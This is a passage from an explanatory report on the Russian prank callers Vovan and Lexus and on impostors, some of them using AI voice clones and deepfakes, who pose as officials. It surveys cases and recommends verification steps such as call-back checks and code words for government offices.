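Kuznetsov's denial does not rule out government influence. In September 2015 he said, in remarks carried by Gazeta.ru, that he chose his targets freely and did not work to order, but that friends sometimes suggested whom to call next. He did not say who the friends were. If one of them works for the government, a suggestion could have much the same effect as an instruction, and both men could still truthfully say that nobody gives them orders.

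### What would settle the matter

The best evidence that the pair work for the state would be a message from a Russian official naming a target before they made the call. Payment records could also help if they showed money for particular hoaxes and not for a television show. The pair have used assistants, translators and voice actors, any of whom could say where the ideas and phone numbers came from. If Britain knew more in March 2022 than it said, it could publish some of it.

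Furlong's *How The Kremlin Bankrolled An Online Comedy Channel* describes a similar case, in which hackers revealed that the Kremlin was secretly paying for a popular Russian YouTube channel known for outrageous videos. Before the leak, viewers could have argued about the channel's independence much as people now argue about Vovan and Lexus.

Proving that the pair are independent would be much harder, because no document can show that nobody ever gave them an instruction. The most persuasive sign would be if they released a new recording that seriously embarrassed a serving Russian minister, and then went unpunished and kept their place on television.

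In 2016 the Meduza interviewer predicted that Anonymous International, a Russian hacking group, would leak the pair's correspondence with the Kremlin within a couple of years. "And then everything will be clear," Kuznetsov replied. Ten years later, no such correspondence seems to have appeared.

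## What checks would expose such a caller?

The same checks would expose Vovan and Lexus whether or not they work for the Russian state. The best is a call-back check, in which staff look up a number for the real person's office themselves and ask whether the request is genuine. This would probably have stopped most of the hoax calls in which the pair impersonated a serving official.

### IST's list of calls to leaders

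Leah Walker's *Playing Telephone*, written for IST in July 2022, collects 20 successful hoax calls from press reports, dating from 2003 to March 2022. It attributes 14 (70%) to Vovan and Lexus, but marks one of these, the video meeting with the Danish parliament's committee, as only "possibly" theirs. The pair had already admitted that call to a Danish journalist. The other callers include two Miami radio hosts, who fooled Hugo Chávez by posing as Fidel Castro and then fooled Castro by posing as Chávez.

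The 70% is a rough figure. Walker meant to include only each country's most important people, such as heads of state and defence ministers, and to leave out sitting senators. But the list includes Kamala Harris, who was a senator when she was called. It also counts the disputed Erdoğan recording as a success. The list omits failed and unpublished calls, and because Vovan and Lexus publish theirs, it may well overstate their share.

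Walker argues that leaders have got used to quick contact by phone, Zoom and WhatsApp, and that they came to depend on it more when the Covid-19 pandemic kept them apart. She doubts that governments added safeguards to match. She thinks a prankster should not be able to talk his way past several officials to reach a leader, and that the weakness lies as much in procedure as in technology.

IST recommends better screening of callers, voice recognition software, and secure communication tools for leaders' everyday use, possibly with encryption keys exchanged in advance. Better screening has the strongest case, because the callers reached officials mostly by persuading their staff. Encryption stops outsiders from listening, but an impostor can use an encrypted line too. Exchanging keys beforehand would help, but only between offices that already know each other.

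Voice recognition looks less useful now that AI can copy voices. *Securing the Signal* (Steins, 2025), a later IST paper on crisis hotlines between nuclear-armed states, rates voiceprints as only medium for security, with a high risk of misuse. It rates iris scans higher. They may suit a hotline with a fixed device at each end, but a minister can hardly demand a scan from an exiled activist before a video call.

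### Other people who impersonate officials

In mid-June 2025 somebody opened an account on the messaging app Signal in the name of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, an American governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two people. These details come from a State Department cable described in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*. The department thought the impostor was using AI-generated voice and text messages to gain access to information or accounts.

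The FBI had already warned that, since April 2025, people had been sending AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior American officials. In December, the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) traced such activity back to 2023. The impostors often began with a subject the target knew well, such as trade or security policy, and some offered a meeting with the president. Vovan and Lexus start their calls in much the same way.

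The most elaborate recent case comes from Singapore. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) describes a victim who got a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the cabinet secretary, inviting him to meet the prime minister, Lawrence Wong. He signed a non-disclosure agreement, which probably made him less willing to ask anyone else about the invitation. He then joined a Zoom meeting in which the scammers used deepfakes to impersonate Wong and other officials. Afterwards he transferred at least S$4.9 million, or about US$3.8 million according to *Southeast Asia’s scammers’ new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026).

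Impostors do not always need AI. In August 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, exchanged messages with someone posing as Susie Wiles, Donald Trump's chief of staff. He grew suspicious and broke off contact, according to an AP report carried by ABC7 San Francisco, *British leader reportedly exchanged messages with impostor of top White House official* (2026). A message from Wiles was welcome because Burnham had been in office for less than a month and was trying to build good relations with the White House.

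Companies are targets too. In November, Kapko (2026) reported in *Authorities accuse trio of using AI deepfakes to defraud $129M from businesses* that three men were accused of impersonating chief executives and lawyers to trick accounting staff into sending money. The FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026) counts nearly 61,000 complaints between January 2025 and July 2026, with losses of more than $1.6 billion. Most of those scammers threatened ordinary people with arrest, and the total does not show how many used AI. These complaints are evidence that posing as an official works, but little evidence of how often anyone tries it on a minister.

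### Why faces, voices and odd remarks are poor evidence

The Singapore police later obtained footage of the fake meeting and found that the speakers' lips did not match their words, all the speech came through one account, and the background was distorted around a partly hidden Zoom logo. The Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) lists these signs but warns that real footage can be difficult to tell from fake. The police could replay the recording, and they already knew it was a scam. The victim saw it once, while he believed he was meeting his prime minister, and bad connections often put sound and picture out of sync even in real meetings.

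Much of that meeting was apparently pre-recorded, so an unexpected question to "Wong" might have exposed it. Vovan and Lexus are harder to catch this way because they talk live and have years of practice at answering questions.

The FBI advises people to look for distorted hands, wrong shadows and a lag in the voice, but warns that AI-generated content is often hard to identify and that a cloned voice can sound nearly identical to the real one. These checks also won't expose a man in makeup, which is probably what the politicians in the Volkov deepfake dispute saw. People who relax because they find no digital flaws are therefore worse off than if they had not checked.

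Waiting for a strange remark is no better, because it usually comes late and the callers could leave it out altogether. A spy would.

### One invented request

Suppose that on a Monday a European energy minister's office receives an email in the name of Ihor Danylenko, chief of staff to Ukraine's energy minister. In this invented case Danylenko is a real official, but an impostor wrote the email. It asks for a 20-minute video call between the two ministers on Thursday about repairs to power stations. A member of parliament has forwarded it with the note "Worth talking to him".

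**The sender's address.** The forwarded copy shows only Danylenko's name, so an assistant asks for the original. The address is on a commercial domain with "ukraine" and "energy" in its name, not on gov.ua, the Ukrainian government's domain. Proofpoint traced similar domains to the pair. The false cabinet secretary in Singapore used Proton Mail, a public email service, and put his supposed title in the address. The false Rubio's display name on Signal looked like a State Department email address, but users can choose any display name.

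A wrong email address is stronger evidence of a hoax than a correct one is of a genuine request, because somebody may have broken into the real account. But some genuine officials write from private accounts, so the assistant should treat an odd domain as a reason to stop and make the next check, not as proof of fraud.

In a **call-back check**, the assistant rings the Ukrainian embassy on a number from a government website, not the one in the email. The assistant should ask whether Ihor Danylenko requested this call on Thursday. The embassy may have to ask Kyiv, but the answer will be no. Asking only whether Danylenko works for the energy minister would make the hoax more convincing, because the embassy would truthfully say yes.

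Victims often make this check too late. The man in Singapore contacted the real cabinet secretary only after he had sent the money. The Jerusalem Post's *UK Prime Minister Burnham messaged someone posing as top Donald Trump aide* reports that the British embassy in Washington raised the Wiles messages with the White House, but only after Burnham had begun corresponding with the impostor.

Even if the request had been genuine, the minister's staff should have created the video link themselves and sent it to an address the embassy had confirmed. Otherwise an impostor who had learned of a real appointment could send his own link.

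**The intermediary.** The assistant also rings the member of parliament and asks how she knows Danylenko. She says he emailed her last week and seemed sensible. She passed on his request without verifying anything, so her note adds no evidence beyond the email itself. An answer such as "I met him in Kyiv, and I rang him yesterday on the number he gave me there" would be much stronger evidence.

This question might have exposed the OpenAI hoax. Wilkins reports the callers' claim that they deceived a real Ukrainian official, who then offered to arrange the meeting. Proofpoint advises caution with people who suddenly get in touch "without prior introduction through a known and verified source". That advice is sensible but incomplete, because a known and honest official can still introduce an impostor. The FBI notes that impostors ask their victims for introductions, and advises people not to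 give an associate's contact details to anyone they have met only online or by phone.

Two offices that deal with each other regularly can **agree on a code word** in person and ask for it on later calls. A question that only the real person could answer can also work. In 2024 an executive at Ferrari stopped an AI voice scam by asking the caller about a book, according to ITPro's *The FBI says hackers are using AI voice clones*. The two energy ministers have never met, so they have no code, and sending one by email would give it to the impostor. This check would help Deividas Matulionis more, since the Lithuanian adviser knew the real Umerov and still mistook an impostor for him.

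If the embassy has not answered by Thursday and the minister wants to go ahead anyway, a rule should limit what the minister says. Until somebody confirms the caller's identity, the minister should repeat only what the government has already said in public and should not guess what allies will do. The minister should answer any offer or request by saying that staff will reply in writing. This doesn't expose the caller, but it gives him little of interest to record. If the OpenAI staff had followed such a rule, they would not have mentioned the possible move to Daybreak Red.

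The rule is hard to follow in a friendly conversation, so staff should treat it as a fallback for calls they could not check in time.

### What stricter checks cost

A call-back check can take a few minutes when an embassy is open and its staff know whom to ask. It can take hours at night or in a crisis, when leaders most need to talk quickly. Steins warns that speed can outweigh caution under such pressure, and suggests preset codes for crisis messages. Rival governments would find it harder to agree on these codes than allies would.

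Genuine callers may also take offence at being checked. A president's aide may dislike having to prove to a junior official in another country that the call is real. Offices can reduce this problem by checking everybody, so that nobody feels singled out. But a small country that needs help from a large one may still decide that annoying it is a greater risk than being hoaxed. *Scammers are making the government harder to trust* (Melear, 2026) describes a related problem in the United States, where government agencies struggle to convince people that their calls and texts are genuine.

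Such checks are hardest on people without an embassy or a press office. Ann Linde had this in mind when she defended her openness to civil society. An exiled opposition politician may have only a personal phone and a few volunteers. A ministry could ask somebody who has met the politician to ring them, or ask for confirmation through a public account the politician has used for years. Staff would need to find that account themselves, because Vovan and Lexus had a domain named after Navalny's team. These methods are slower and less certain than ringing an embassy, but much fairer than refusing everyone without one.

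Dissidents also have to check the officials who contact them. The State Department cable described a separate campaign, which began in April 2025, in which someone posed as a department official who did not exist and invited activists, scholars and journalists to a meeting. The invitation was a way to get into their Gmail accounts, and security companies linked the campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service, CBS News reported.

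### What victims changed afterwards

The Danish committee decided to screen its online meetings in advance, but it is unclear what the screening involves. North Macedonia's new security rules of July 2019 did not stop a caller posing as Greta Thunberg from reaching Zoran Zaev. Either the rules did not cover calls arranged by the country's own diplomatic missions, as that one was, or somebody failed to follow them.

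The State Department alerted all its embassies and consulates to the Rubio impersonator, so their staff could at least warn the governments they dealt with. It said only that it "continuously takes steps" to improve its own defences. The Swedish foreign ministry gave a similar assurance about its routines, and OpenAI told Biddle that it "took action" but didn't name any measure either.

While British ministers' phone numbers were appearing online, Burnham said the Wiles messages had "zero consequence", as Nerozzi (2026) reported in *Burnham*. His spokesperson declined to discuss the matter because it concerned national security. By contrast, the Singapore police published the false cabinet secretary's email address and screenshots of his messages, which others could compare with messages they had received.

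Governments and companies have some reason to keep their codes and personal questions secret, since an impostor who knows which question is coming can prepare an answer. But a call-back check works even if the caller expects it, so there is little risk in disclosing it, and OpenAI and the Swedish ministry could have said whether they now use one.
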